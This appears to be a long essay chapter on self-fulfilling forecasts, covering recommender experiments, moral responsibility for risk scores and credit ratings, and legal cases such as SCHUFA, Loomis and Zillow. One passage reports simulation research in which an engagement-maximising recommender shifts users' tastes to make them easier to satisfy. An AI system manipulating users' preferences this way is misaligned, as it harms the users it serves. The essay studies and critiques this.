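Users became more likely to watch the videos they received in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. This counts against the rival explanation that the clips advertised celebrity content and made people want more of it. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. The treated group did not watch more live streams, which the experiment's ranking change did not affect. This suggests that the clips did not make people fonder of the platform in general. Novelty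 seems unlikely to explain an effect that lasted eight weeks.

Other evidence fits less well with the account that the system discovered a taste for celebrities. If it had, celebrity videos should have gained the most, but games gained far more. Celebrity entertainment made up only about 2% of recommendations, so its 0.6% increase means one extra video every three weeks for the average treated user. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change among users who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

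A change in viewing habits could also explain much of the result. The system uses the time of day to score videos. If the campaign led people to stay up later, and the system recommends more games and anime at night, their feeds would have changed even if its estimates of their tastes had not. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help to test this. A better test would be to repeat the campaign and leave the responses to the clips out of the training data for a random half of the treated users. If the increase then lasted only among users whose responses were included, the system's learning must have caused it.

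If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign made the recommendations more accurate, and people kept watching when they might otherwise have slept. Whether the recommendations were also better depends on what they should predict.

### When tastes change

Clicks are the easiest thing to predict and check, but they are weak evidence of what someone wants. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that clicks and viewing time correlate poorly with people's second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. When someone watches a video only because it is eye-catching, the site's records look the same as they would if the person preferred videos of that kind.

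The site could instead ask people the next day whether they were glad they had watched. That would be a better test of the videos people watched at 3 a.m., although many users would not answer. But recommendations can influence that judgement too. Someone who has watched conspiracy videos for a year may sincerely say that they were worth watching.

Another standard is the counterfactual preference the user would have had under a different recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period can gain by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues train a model on past feeds and choices to predict how tastes would develop under a new recommender before anyone uses it. They compare this prediction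 with how tastes would develop under a random feed, which they call the "natural" shift.

The test used simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items they chose, judged first by their tastes at the time, then by their initial tastes, and finally by the tastes they would have had under a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
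|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all three values over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored best by users' tastes at the time, but only because it had changed those tastes. By users' original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. Maximising all three values nearly prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight. A platform would probably disagree, although engagement was only 8% lower than with the recommender that considered just the next choice.

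The simulation shows that such an incentive can work, but not that any real platform manipulates its users this way. Carroll and colleagues built their simulated users so that certain tastes made choices more predictable and therefore more profitable. A random feed is also a strange baseline for what is natural, because people don't choose what to watch at random. Against that baseline, a recommender that helps someone discover jazz may look as suspicious as one that gets them hooked on gambling videos. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

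Later work has not settled which preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define good behaviour by an AI system that can change people's preferences, and suggests there may be no definitive best one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would instead limit how far a system may move preferences away from a baseline, in total and at each step. For example, a platform might let its feed raise a user's taste for very short videos by at most one point a month and five points in all. Such limits could prevent large, fast changes, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

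A platform could measure part of its feed's effect on users' tastes without a simulation. It could give a random group of consenting users a less personalised feed for several months, then offer them and its other users the same selection of videos. Differences in what the two groups chose would show how the usual feed had changed tastes on average, though not how it had changed any one person's.

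### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Real users' political attitudes seem harder to shift than the tastes of Carroll and colleagues' simulated users. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. They recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove and add posts. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. Each participant either kept the platforms' own rankings or received one of the five alternatives:

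- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and lowered those containing insults or moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.
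- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

These were large changes. The two bridging algorithms moved posts by an average of about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. Yet across all five algorithms, an index of hostility between the parties fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged about 40 points on a 100-point scale, narrowed by about 1.5 points, a result significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare this narrowing to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation in America. They found no significant effect on well-being, empathy or support for political violence, or on news knowledge, even with Add News.

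Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A platform that judged Add News only by users' reported experiences might have rejected it, even though it was one of the two algorithms that significantly reduced hostility.

In the paper's main engagement figures, daily time rose by 0.32 minutes on X, from an average of about 3 minutes, and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. The paper presents these as averages for all five algorithms, but gives almost identical figures for the two bridging algorithms alone. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute, so the main figures probably describe only the bridging algorithms. They still suggest that X could have made its feed less hostile without losing users' time, which would mean that its own ranking was not optimal if it was trying to maximise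 that time.

An earlier, more narrowly aimed experiment had a similar effect on attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed how often 1,256 users of X saw posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. People who saw fewer of these posts for a week felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but the survey afterwards showed no detectable change. Seeing fewer or more of these posts did not significantly affect engagement.

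Ranking seems to affect people's clicks much more than their opinions of their opponents. An auditor who finds that a platform has great performative power over clicks can't assume it has similar power over opinions.

Both experiments changed only a few people's feeds. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and only 3,739 participants completed the final survey. They expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's ranking, because journalists, politicians and other users would have a reason to write different posts. That is plausible, but researchers can't test it with a browser extension. The platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities chosen at random, and compare what their members wrote as well as what they read.

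## Who is morally responsible for the outcome

When a low credit score leads to a higher interest rate and the borrower defaults, the lender can say that it only charged for the risk the credit bureau reported. The bureau can say that it only reported the risk. Both may be sincere, and nobody has answered for the default. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts tend to produce this result even when nobody is trying to avoid blame. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

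1. A forecaster tries to find out what will happen, and a deployer tries to plan for it. Neither is trying to make it happen.
2. Both treat the outcome as independent of what they do, although the use of the forecast affects it. King and Mertens call this a process mistake.
3. People are answerable for an outcome if it makes sense to ask what justified them in bringing it about. Someone who has made a process mistake has no justification to offer, because they don't know they helped to bring it about.
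4. The forecast comes true, so nothing seems to have gone wrong and nobody asks.
5. Checks of the forecaster's record show that it is accurate, so people trust the forecasts more and rely on them more widely.

King and Mertens credit the idea of answerability to the philosopher Angela Smith. They distinguish their problem from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to single anyone out. A process mistake can leave an outcome unexplained even if only two people were involved.

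Companies sometimes divide work in ways that make process mistakes more likely. King and Mertens quote advice from the Harvard Business Review to separate the statisticians from the managers who use their results. In its example, analysts at a large industrial company forecast staffing needs from holidays, absences and work rules, and managers saw only a simple display of the staff they would need and what to do about it. Suppose the display shows a forecast of many absences at one site, and the manager makes everyone else work overtime. If they fall ill from exhaustion, absences rise as forecast. The analysts don't know about the overtime, which the manager ordered without knowing how they made the forecast.

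The weakest step is the inference that people who didn't know about the problem have nothing to answer for. Even if it makes little sense to ask the manager, "Why did you make your staff ill?", it makes sense to ask, "Why didn't you check whether the overtime was making them ill?" Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have known better, and self-fulfilling prophecies have been documented since Merton described them in 1948. King and Mertens accept that some deployers should have foreseen the problem. They compare process mistakes to implicit bias, which people can learn to notice even if they aren't fully accountable for having it. That comparison is too generous to a large lender, which can hire people to look for the problem.

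### Errors without error signals

The later steps of the argument still hold despite this objection, because even a careful deployer needs some sign that something is wrong. King and Mertens call mistakes that give no such sign "errors without error signals". In their imaginary city, the captains whose forecasts failed had reason to complain, but the captain who sent extra officers to random hotspots did not.

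Whether people see signs of an error depends partly on what they check. In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital that checked only the AUC would have seen no error, but one that also checked calibration would have had a warning.

People who miss an error may then treat outcomes that the forecast influenced as independent evidence, which King and Mertens call a retrospective process mistake. This can start either of two feedback loops. In a credibility loop, the forecasts stay the same but the deployer trusts them more and acts on them more strongly. In an outcome loop, the forecaster trains the next model on the affected outcomes, so the forecasts change. A credibility loop can reinforce any reason people have for trusting a forecast, including a prejudice. If a police captain trusts predicted crime hotspots because they match the captain's view of a neighbourhood,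 the extra arrests there will seem to confirm that view.

### The coma case

A forecast can fulfil itself without a process mistake. King and Mertens describe doctors whose neurological tests predict a "poor outcome" (death or a severe disorder of consciousness) for a patient in a coma. The doctors consider the patient's interests and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Everyone involved knew that a poor prognosis would lead to this decision. According to King and Mertens, nobody intended a poor outcome as such, because the aim was to avoid something worse.

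The doctors are answerable for the death, whether or not they intended it, because they foresaw it and chose it over the alternative. They can also give reasons, such as the prognosis and what the patient would have wanted. The first three steps of the argument therefore don't apply to this case, but the error signal is still missing. Suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, the doctors withdraw life support from all of them, and all 100 die. The test's record is perfect whether 95 of them or only 60 would have had a poor outcome on life support.

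If the doctors become more confident in the test with each death, they make a retrospective process mistake, even though they understood each decision. To learn how good the test is, they need to follow patients who had a poor prognosis but stayed on life support, perhaps because their families objected to withdrawing it. These patients may differ from the others, for example by being younger, so the doctors need to compare the groups carefully.

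King and Mertens suggest that people arguably bear less moral responsibility for an outcome that would have happened anyway. On that view, the doctors bear less responsibility for the deaths of patients who would never have recovered. But they can't tell which patients those were, and each patient's family will assume that theirs was one of them. A doctor can reasonably defend relying on an accepted test. The people who approved the test would find their decision harder to defend if their evidence consisted of deaths that followed the test's own predictions.

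### Duties for makers and users of risk tools

Courts also use forecasts to make decisions that are hard to reverse. Some judges see a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will offend again. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) describes a hypothetical defendant, Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested for possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. A risk tool rates Tyler as high risk, so the judge rules out probation and imposes the maximum sentence of five years. In prison, a cellmate extorts money from Tyler, who joins a gang for protection and owes it favours in return. Within six months of release, Tyler kills a man in a robbery that goes wrong, and this counts as another correct prediction in the tool's record.

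This can happen outside a story only if risk scores affect sentences and prison makes people more likely to offend again. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite evidence for both. Judges report using the scores, more often to treat low-risk defendants leniently than to treat high-risk ones harshly, though they vary widely in how they use them and often depart from the tools' recommendations. A Wisconsin judge cited a score when refusing Eric Loomis probation. Several studies also found that people sent to prison reoffended more than similar people given community sentences, though judges may have known things about these defendants that the researchers didn't. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen present their argument as proof that the problem is possible, and don't claim to have found a real case like Tyler's.

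A tool can also learn from self-fulfilling judgements that people made before it existed. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's 2023 draft of *Making a Murderer* gives an example in which judges have long been harsher on defendants with blue hair. Suppose hair colour has no other connection with crime, and that 20% of people reoffend after probation and 40% after prison. If judges imprison 80% of blue-haired defendants and 20% of the rest, 36% of the blue-haired defendants will reoffend, compared with 24% of the others. A tool that uses hair colour will therefore predict reoffending better than one that doesn't. Comparing people who received the same sentence would expose the error, because hair colour makes no difference among them.

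Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers and users to pursue explainability-in-context, their term for explaining both how a tool calculates a score and how it affects the people and institutions around it. Their 2023 draft proposed that developers and users have a duty to ensure that a tool predicts only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction, and a duty to answer for any harm that results if they fail to do so.

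Nobody could fulfil the duty to predict only independent behaviour if it were taken literally, because every defendant receives some sentence and a risk of reoffending is always a risk under that sentence. Counting only the people who would reoffend whatever their sentence would not solve the problem, because they can't be identified from the data. If 20% of a group reoffend after probation and 40% after prison, the share who would reoffend after either could be anything from zero to 20%. Even a perfect randomised trial would not narrow that range, because nobody serves both sentences.

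The duty would also forbid some of the most useful forecasts. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that a working early-warning system should make predictions that negate themselves. Wisconsin's dropout warnings, for example, were meant to prevent the dropouts they predicted. The draft's reply to a similar objection was that explainability-in-context requires people to understand a tool's effects, not to remove them. That reply is sensible, but it conflicts with a rule against predicting behaviour that the tool affects.

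The published article changed the rule but kept the duty to answer for harm. The new version requires developers and users to make sure that a tool provides information about its possible effects and that decision-makers take this information into account. An ideal tool would now include both the effects of the prediction and other influences, and separate the two, rather than exclude the prediction's effects.

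A developer could meet the revised duty with conditional forecasts, as the draft had suggested. A judge would see, for example, a 20% risk of reoffending after probation and a 40% risk after prison, and a defence lawyer could use the difference to argue against prison. The judge might still choose prison to protect the public during the sentence, but would know that it was expected to raise the risk of reoffending afterwards. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can estimate these risks by comparing the defendants of strict and lenient judges, much as a lender can compare loan officers.

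Even so, developers had made little progress when the draft appeared. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no tool that accounted for the effect of the sentence. The British reconviction scale that strongly influenced COMPAS, the best-known American tool, did not account for it, as the scale's designers acknowledged in 1998.

One objection is that such a demanding standard could keep useful tools out of the courts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they aren't asking for a moratorium, and that a judge's own opinion of a defendant can also be self-fulfilling, in ways that are harder to examine. This is a good reason to prefer a tool, but only if people study its effects. Otherwise, the tool may make the same mistake look objective.

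Information about a tool's effects also changes who is responsible for the harm. Suppose judges imprison 100 defendants from the group above, and 40 reoffend instead of the 20 who would have done so without prison. If the developer supplied a single score and never investigated the effect of prison, it is responsible for that failure, and the courts are responsible for not asking. If the developer reported the risks with and without prison and the judges ignored them, the judges bear most of the responsibility.

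Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that regulators and policymakers also have new responsibilities. They complain that researchers on algorithmic fairness have focused on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to performative forecasts. Extending responsibility to regulators and policymakers makes sense because developers and courts each hold only part of the evidence. A developer can't make courts record which scores a judge saw, and a single court has too few cases to measure the effect of its own sentences, but a regulator could solve both problems.

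### Forecasts meant to change behaviour

Some forecasters influence outcomes on purpose. In 2021 van Basshuysen and three colleagues argued that this influence could count in favour of a model, such as a Covid-19 projection that frightened people into keeping their distance. They compared the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle. But they thought evaluators should credit a model for such effects only afterwards, and that scientists should not choose a model for the effects they hoped it would have.

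The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that influence "is never a legitimate purpose for a model" (quoted in Ortmann 2025, *Performative Paternalism*). Their best argument is about who gets to weigh costs against benefits. Suppose people would accept a month of lockdown to prevent 5,000 deaths, but not fewer. Modellers who think a lockdown would prevent 3,000 deaths, and who personally consider that enough, could publish a figure of 8,000. People would then agree to a lockdown they would have rejected had they known the modellers' real estimate. The modellers would have replaced the public's judgement with their own while appearing only to supply facts.

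Ortmann identifies four possible wrongs in such behaviour: the scientists hide what they are doing, take a decision that belongs to others, misdescribe the world, and may bring about something that people don't want. Ortmann's first defence of deliberate influence is that it doesn't always involve these wrongs. When a government hires economists to design an auction, everybody knows that their models will shape how people bid. The doctor's warning is open too, but Ortmann concedes that it is a poor example, because "If you exercise, you will live longer" is true whether or not the patient exercises, and so isn't performative on a narrow definition.

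Some of the disagreement is about what terms mean. In *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, Ortmann distinguishes statements that have any effect from those whose effects make them more or less true. Winsberg and Harvard don't object to scientists who tell people truthfully what each policy would do and leave the choice to them. If that counts as deliberate influence, almost everyone accepts it.

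But truthful conditional forecasts don't remove the problem entirely. In Ortmann's example, an economist correctly announces that a bank will suffer a run if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. After weeks of publicity, customers are so nervous that withdrawals by 5% would be enough to start one. The economist's statement has become wrong because people heard it, although it left every decision to them.

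Ortmann's bolder argument concerns climate change. Scholars often describe it as a tragedy of the commons, in which every country keeps emitting greenhouse gases because each does better by emitting, whatever the others do. Kopec suggested in 2017 that this description might fulfil itself by persuading governments that cooperation is hopeless. If so, Ortmann argues, scholars can keep using the model, stop making predictions, or switch to another model, such as one in which cooperation grows over time. Each option affects what governments do, and nobody can get the consent of everyone it affects. Since scholars can't avoid choosing, at least one option must be justifiable. Ortmann concludes that making such a choice on other people's behalf is sometimes justified, and calls this performative paternalism.

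If scholars have to choose a model, some choice must be permissible, but it doesn't follow that they may choose one because of its effects. A scholar who picks the model with the best evidence also influences governments, without misleading anyone. Ortmann replies that ignoring a foreseeable harm is a value judgement too. This is persuasive when the evidence supports two models equally well, as Ortmann thinks it does here, because scholars can't then choose between them on accuracy. It doesn't support the modellers who publish a forecast of 8,000 when they believe the figure is 3,000. It also assumes that the tragedy of the commons model discourages cooperation, but the model might instead convince governments that they need a treaty.

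Scholars could also explain openly why they prefer one model. Ortmann thinks this won't always be possible, since a short summary for policymakers has no room for an elaborate account of its own influence. But even a short summary could include a one-sentence explanation.

King and Mertens argue that a forecast can't be deliberately self-fulfilling if everyone understands what is happening, because people would then regard it as a plan, not a prediction. This is true of some forecasts, but not of the newspaper's forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run. Even if depositors knew that the forecast was right only because others would act on it, each would still have good reason to withdraw. Openness about a forecast's influence therefore doesn't always remove it. A forecaster who deliberately brings about an outcome and then denies any part in it is guilty of "agency laundering", a term King and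 Mertens borrow from other philosophers.

### Dominant forecasters

A forecast that a bank will fail may do great harm if a famous economist makes it on television, but does little if a stranger makes it on a bus. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen attributes the difference to the forecast's reach (how many people learn of it, and who they are), its acceptance (how far they believe it) and its relevance (whether it matters to anything they might do). A prediction that a cryptocurrency will soar has no effect if it reaches only people who would never buy any, even if they all believe it. The term "performative power" comes from Hardt and colleagues' work on measuring the power of platforms, but van Basshuysen applies it to individual forecasts and theories.

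Van Basshuysen sees a danger in weak forecasts that have a strong influence, but doesn't object to even great influence if a forecast is good enough to deserve it. Van Basshuysen calls it a monopoly when one weak forecast has this influence, and a "tyranny of the majority" when many similar ones have it together. The example of both is a 2010 paper by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of GDP to negative growth. Governments used it to justify cuts in public spending. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and two colleagues reported a spreadsheet error and several flaws in the paper's methods. By then other economists had published similar findings, which had probably added to its influence.

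On this account, scientists answer for the quality of their forecasts and for harmful effects they can anticipate. They have only limited responsibility for how influential the forecasts become, because they often can't predict or control that influence. Epidemiologists, for example, did not create the sudden demand for their projections in early 2020. Universities, journals, the press and political institutions share the responsibility for preventing a few voices from dominating. Scientists bear more of this responsibility if they win attention by stating extreme views with too much confidence.

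This division of responsibility is less favourable to companies. A credit bureau seeks reach and acceptance by selling its scores to as many lenders as possible, and the scores are relevant because lenders buy them to act on them. Unlike an epidemiologist, the bureau can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't expect this influence.

Van Basshuysen's test also misses some harm. It rates a forecast that matches the resulting outcome above one that doesn't, though van Basshuysen allows that stricter standards may exist. The newspaper's forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run therefore passes, however many depositors it reaches.

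A forecast's dominance also makes its harm harder to detect. If lenders use different credit scores, some may offer a borrower a low rate while others don't, and comparing the results shows how the rate affects repayment. That comparison is impossible when every lender uses the same score and none offers the low rate. The more widely people use a forecast, the more its maker should do to test its effects, because nobody else's forecasts will reveal them.

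### A credit bureau, a lender and a borrower

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm to the extent that the person contributed to it, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it. The credit example shows how these conditions apply to a forecast. The 1,000 borrowers of Westville, the imaginary town, pay 20% interest because of their scores, and 120 of them default. At 10% interest, 80 would have defaulted, so the question is who is responsible for the other 40 defaults.

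The lender meets all three conditions. It set the rate that caused the defaults, it could have known from published experiments that higher rates cause some defaults, and it could have charged less. It may still have a justification, because a lower rate might not cover its costs and the borrowers might prefer an expensive loan to none. But a lender can offer this justification only if it knows that its rate causes defaults. If it believes that the people of Westville are simply worse at repaying, it has made a process mistake and does not see that its rate needs justifying.

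The bureau contributed too, because the lender would not have charged 20% without the score. It could foresee that lenders would use the score to set rates, since they buy it partly for that purpose. It couldn't prevent the lender from charging 20%, but it could have offered a forecast of the risk at each interest rate, or warned lenders that its score described people already paying the higher rate. Its share of responsibility doesn't reduce the lender's, because the 40 defaults would not have happened without both the score and the rate.

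The borrowers agreed to the loans and missed the payments, and some could have paid. Others lost their jobs, which in the Mexican experiment raised the risk of default far more than a higher interest rate did. Borrowers could foresee that a higher rate would be harder to pay, but probably not that a lower one was possible, because the score appeared to describe a fact about them. It is fair to expect people to pay debts they can afford, but not to blame them for the difference between 80 defaults and 120, which they had no way to discover.

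Blame is harder to assign when one of the 120 complains, because nobody can tell which of them would have repaid at the lower rate. If the higher rate prevented no defaults, the chance that it caused any particular one is 40 in 120, or one in three. The lender could truthfully tell each borrower that the default would probably have happened anyway, even though the higher rate caused 40 of the defaults. The lender is therefore responsible for the results of its policy even when nobody can show that it is responsible for a particular borrower's default.

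When a borrower has several lenders, there may be no single lender whose decision changed the outcome. Suppose five lenders each charge a borrower an extra $25 a month because of the same low score. The borrower can afford $80 more a month, but not $125, and defaults. If any one lender had charged the ordinary rate, the extra cost would have been $100 and the borrower would still have defaulted. Each lender can therefore correctly say that its own decision changed nothing. The bureau set no rates, but it had more influence over the outcome than any one lender, because a higher score would have removed all five increases.

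The bureau and the lenders can also find out more than the borrower can. A lender can test a lower rate on some of its borrowers, and a bureau can compare the results from many lenders. Once they know that such a test is possible and affordable, ignorance of the 40 defaults no longer excuses either of them.

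## Legal responsibility for forecasts and scores

Courts ask who made a decision and whether anyone was careless. They seldom ask whether a forecast changed the outcome it predicted, so a lender or credit bureau may have a good defence even if its forecast helped to cause a default.

### Is a score a decision?

In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the data she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

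The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender her score. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a loan. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the lender could not have given her a full one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

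A bureau may therefore calculate such a score only if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with that person makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Those protections must allow the person to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

The ruling makes a bureau's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores, which gives the bureau a legal reason to find out. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", and the case concerned a refusal, so it is less clear what happens if a score is one factor among several or only raises the interest rate.

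A later case dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the assessment used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

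A borrower in Westville, the imaginary town where borrowers pay 20% interest, could learn from such an explanation that they would score 8% with an Eastville address. They would probably conclude that people in Westville are worse at repaying. The GDPR also entitles people to learn the "envisaged consequences" of an automated decision. A court could read this to include the effect of a higher interest rate on the risk of default, but the Austrian case was about how the company had used the customer's data.

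The German law quoted in the SCHUFA judgment forbids scores based on address data alone and requires that people receive notice if a score uses their address at all. The data must also be demonstrably relevant to the behaviour that the score predicts. A Westville address would pass this test, because the higher interest rate has made it relevant.

American law places the main duty to explain on the lender. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give specific reasons to applicants they refuse, and the regulations do not accept a failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason. An applicant who accepts a more expensive loan than the one requested has no such right. The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly fills this gap. A lender that uses a credit report to set materially worse terms than many other customers get must generally tell the borrower so, or send applicants their scores.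 Neither law requires anyone to estimate the same borrower's risk at a lower interest rate.

### Did the score change the sentence?

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The risk tool COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

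Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because COMPAS's owner kept its method secret and so prevented defendants from checking its accuracy. The judge refused, saying that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld that decision and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community, as long as it isn't the deciding factor. That assessment is hard to separate from the decision to imprison, because a judge who thinks an offender can't live safely in the community has a reason to choose prison.

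Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that the judge made the wrong comparison. To show that the score had no influence, the judge would have had to say that a different score would have led to the same sentence. Suppose a judge imprisons anyone whose risk of reoffending seems to be above 50%, and would put a defendant's risk at 60% without a score. A high score raises the estimate to 70%, and a low one would have cut it to 40%. This judge can truthfully say that the defendant would have gone to prison even without the score, but a low score would have meant probation.

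The right comparison depends on the question. Loomis wanted a hearing at which the judge would not consider the score, so the judge's comparison was relevant. Loomis's lawyer conceded that the defence would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But a regulator who wants to know whether scores influence sentences needs Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's comparison. A judge's own account is weak evidence in either case, because it describes a hearing that never took place. The European court had better evidence, since it relied on a finding about what banks usually did.

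The Wisconsin court also came close to recognising that a risk score could be self-fulfilling. Its opinion begins with a warning from the American Bar Association that placing low-risk offenders with higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend. The court then listed cautions that must accompany COMPAS scores, including that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. It did not include a caution that the sentence might bring about the predicted crime. It did recommend constantly monitoring the tools and adjusting them to changing populations. If developers adjust them using the records of people who went to prison because of their scores, the new scores will include the effects of prison.

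### Proving harm to one person

Even if a court accepted that forecasts can cause harm, it would usually need to know whom this forecast had harmed. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss. The lender's high rate in Westville caused 40 of the 120 defaults, but the chance that it caused any particular default is only one in three, so every borrower who defaulted would lose in court.

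The result reverses if the higher rate more than doubles the risk of default. If 170 borrowers defaulted at the high rate and 80 would have defaulted at the low one, the chance that the high rate caused any one default would be 90 in 170, or 53%. All 170 could then win, including the 80 who would have defaulted anyway. American courts have sometimes used a similar doubling test in cases about drugs and chemicals.

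In practice, differences in interest rates probably have too small an effect on defaults to pass this test. In the Mexican credit card experiment, the 30-percentage-point difference in rates accounted for about 2.5 of every 19 defaults at the highest rate. Assuming the higher rate prevented no defaults, the chance that it caused any given default was about 13%. A regulator can act on the total number of defaults, but an individual borrower would need much stronger evidence that the rate caused their own.

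### Liability for a wrong forecast

Homeowners in Illinois sued Zillow in 2017 because they thought its estimates undervalued their homes and made them harder to sell. According to Studer, one complained that the gap between the estimate and the asking price had "scared away" buyers. Zillow refused to raise the estimates or remove the homes from its site. Justia's summary of the case, *Patel v. Zillow, Inc* (2019), gives the median error of the estimates as less than 6%, with errors of more than 20% in about 15% of sales.

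A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case against Zillow. Zillow had labelled its figures as estimates, so the court treated them as opinions, which Illinois's law on deceptive trade practices does not cover. GeekWire reports that Judge Frank Easterbrook added that the estimating process is most accurate when its errors favour neither sellers nor buyers, so Zillow did not have to change estimates that owners considered too low.

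Easterbrook's point about accuracy is sound, but it doesn't resolve the owners' complaint, because errors that cancel out across the market can still lower the sale price of one undervalued home. Fu and colleagues' figures imply that an estimate that is 10% too low reduces the sale price by about 0.8%, or about $4,000 on a $500,000 home, even if the owner doesn't lower the asking price. The court could dismiss the case without deciding whether the estimates had any such effect.

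Calling a forecast an opinion does not always protect the forecaster from liability. In 2006 the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its highest rating, AAA, to complex notes created by the bank ABN AMRO. Bathurst Regional Council and other councils in New South Wales bought some of the notes and lost most of their money. In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia held that the rating implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it. Neither was true, partly because the agency had accepted the bank's figure for market volatility, which was far too low.

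The agency had no contract with the councils, but the court held that it still owed them a duty of care. The agency knew that investors would rely on the rating, and the councils could not realistically check it themselves. An appeal court upheld the agency's liability in 2014.

Traffic forecasts have led to similar claims. AECOM's Australian business forecast that about 100,000 vehicles a day would eventually use Brisbane's Clem7 road tunnel, which opened in 2010. Traffic was less than a third of that, and the operator went into receivership in 2011. AECOM agreed in 2015 to pay US$201 million to settle the receivers' claim, and a class action by investors settled for A$121 million in 2016. Both claims alleged that people had lost money by relying on a careless forecast, though settlements don't establish what the law is.

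Liability in these Australian cases did not depend on whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes they predicted. The forecasts influenced people's willingness to invest, but the AAA rating did not cause the market movements that ruined the notes, and the traffic forecast did not keep drivers out of the tunnel.

Liability that depends on reliance is poorly suited to self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a rating agency carelessly downgrades a sound company, lenders demand higher interest, and the company defaults. The company has suffered a loss but did not rely on the rating, and the default makes the rating look right. Investors who relied on the downgrade and sold their bonds have avoided a loss. A borrower with a low credit score is in the same position as the company, because the lender relies on the score.

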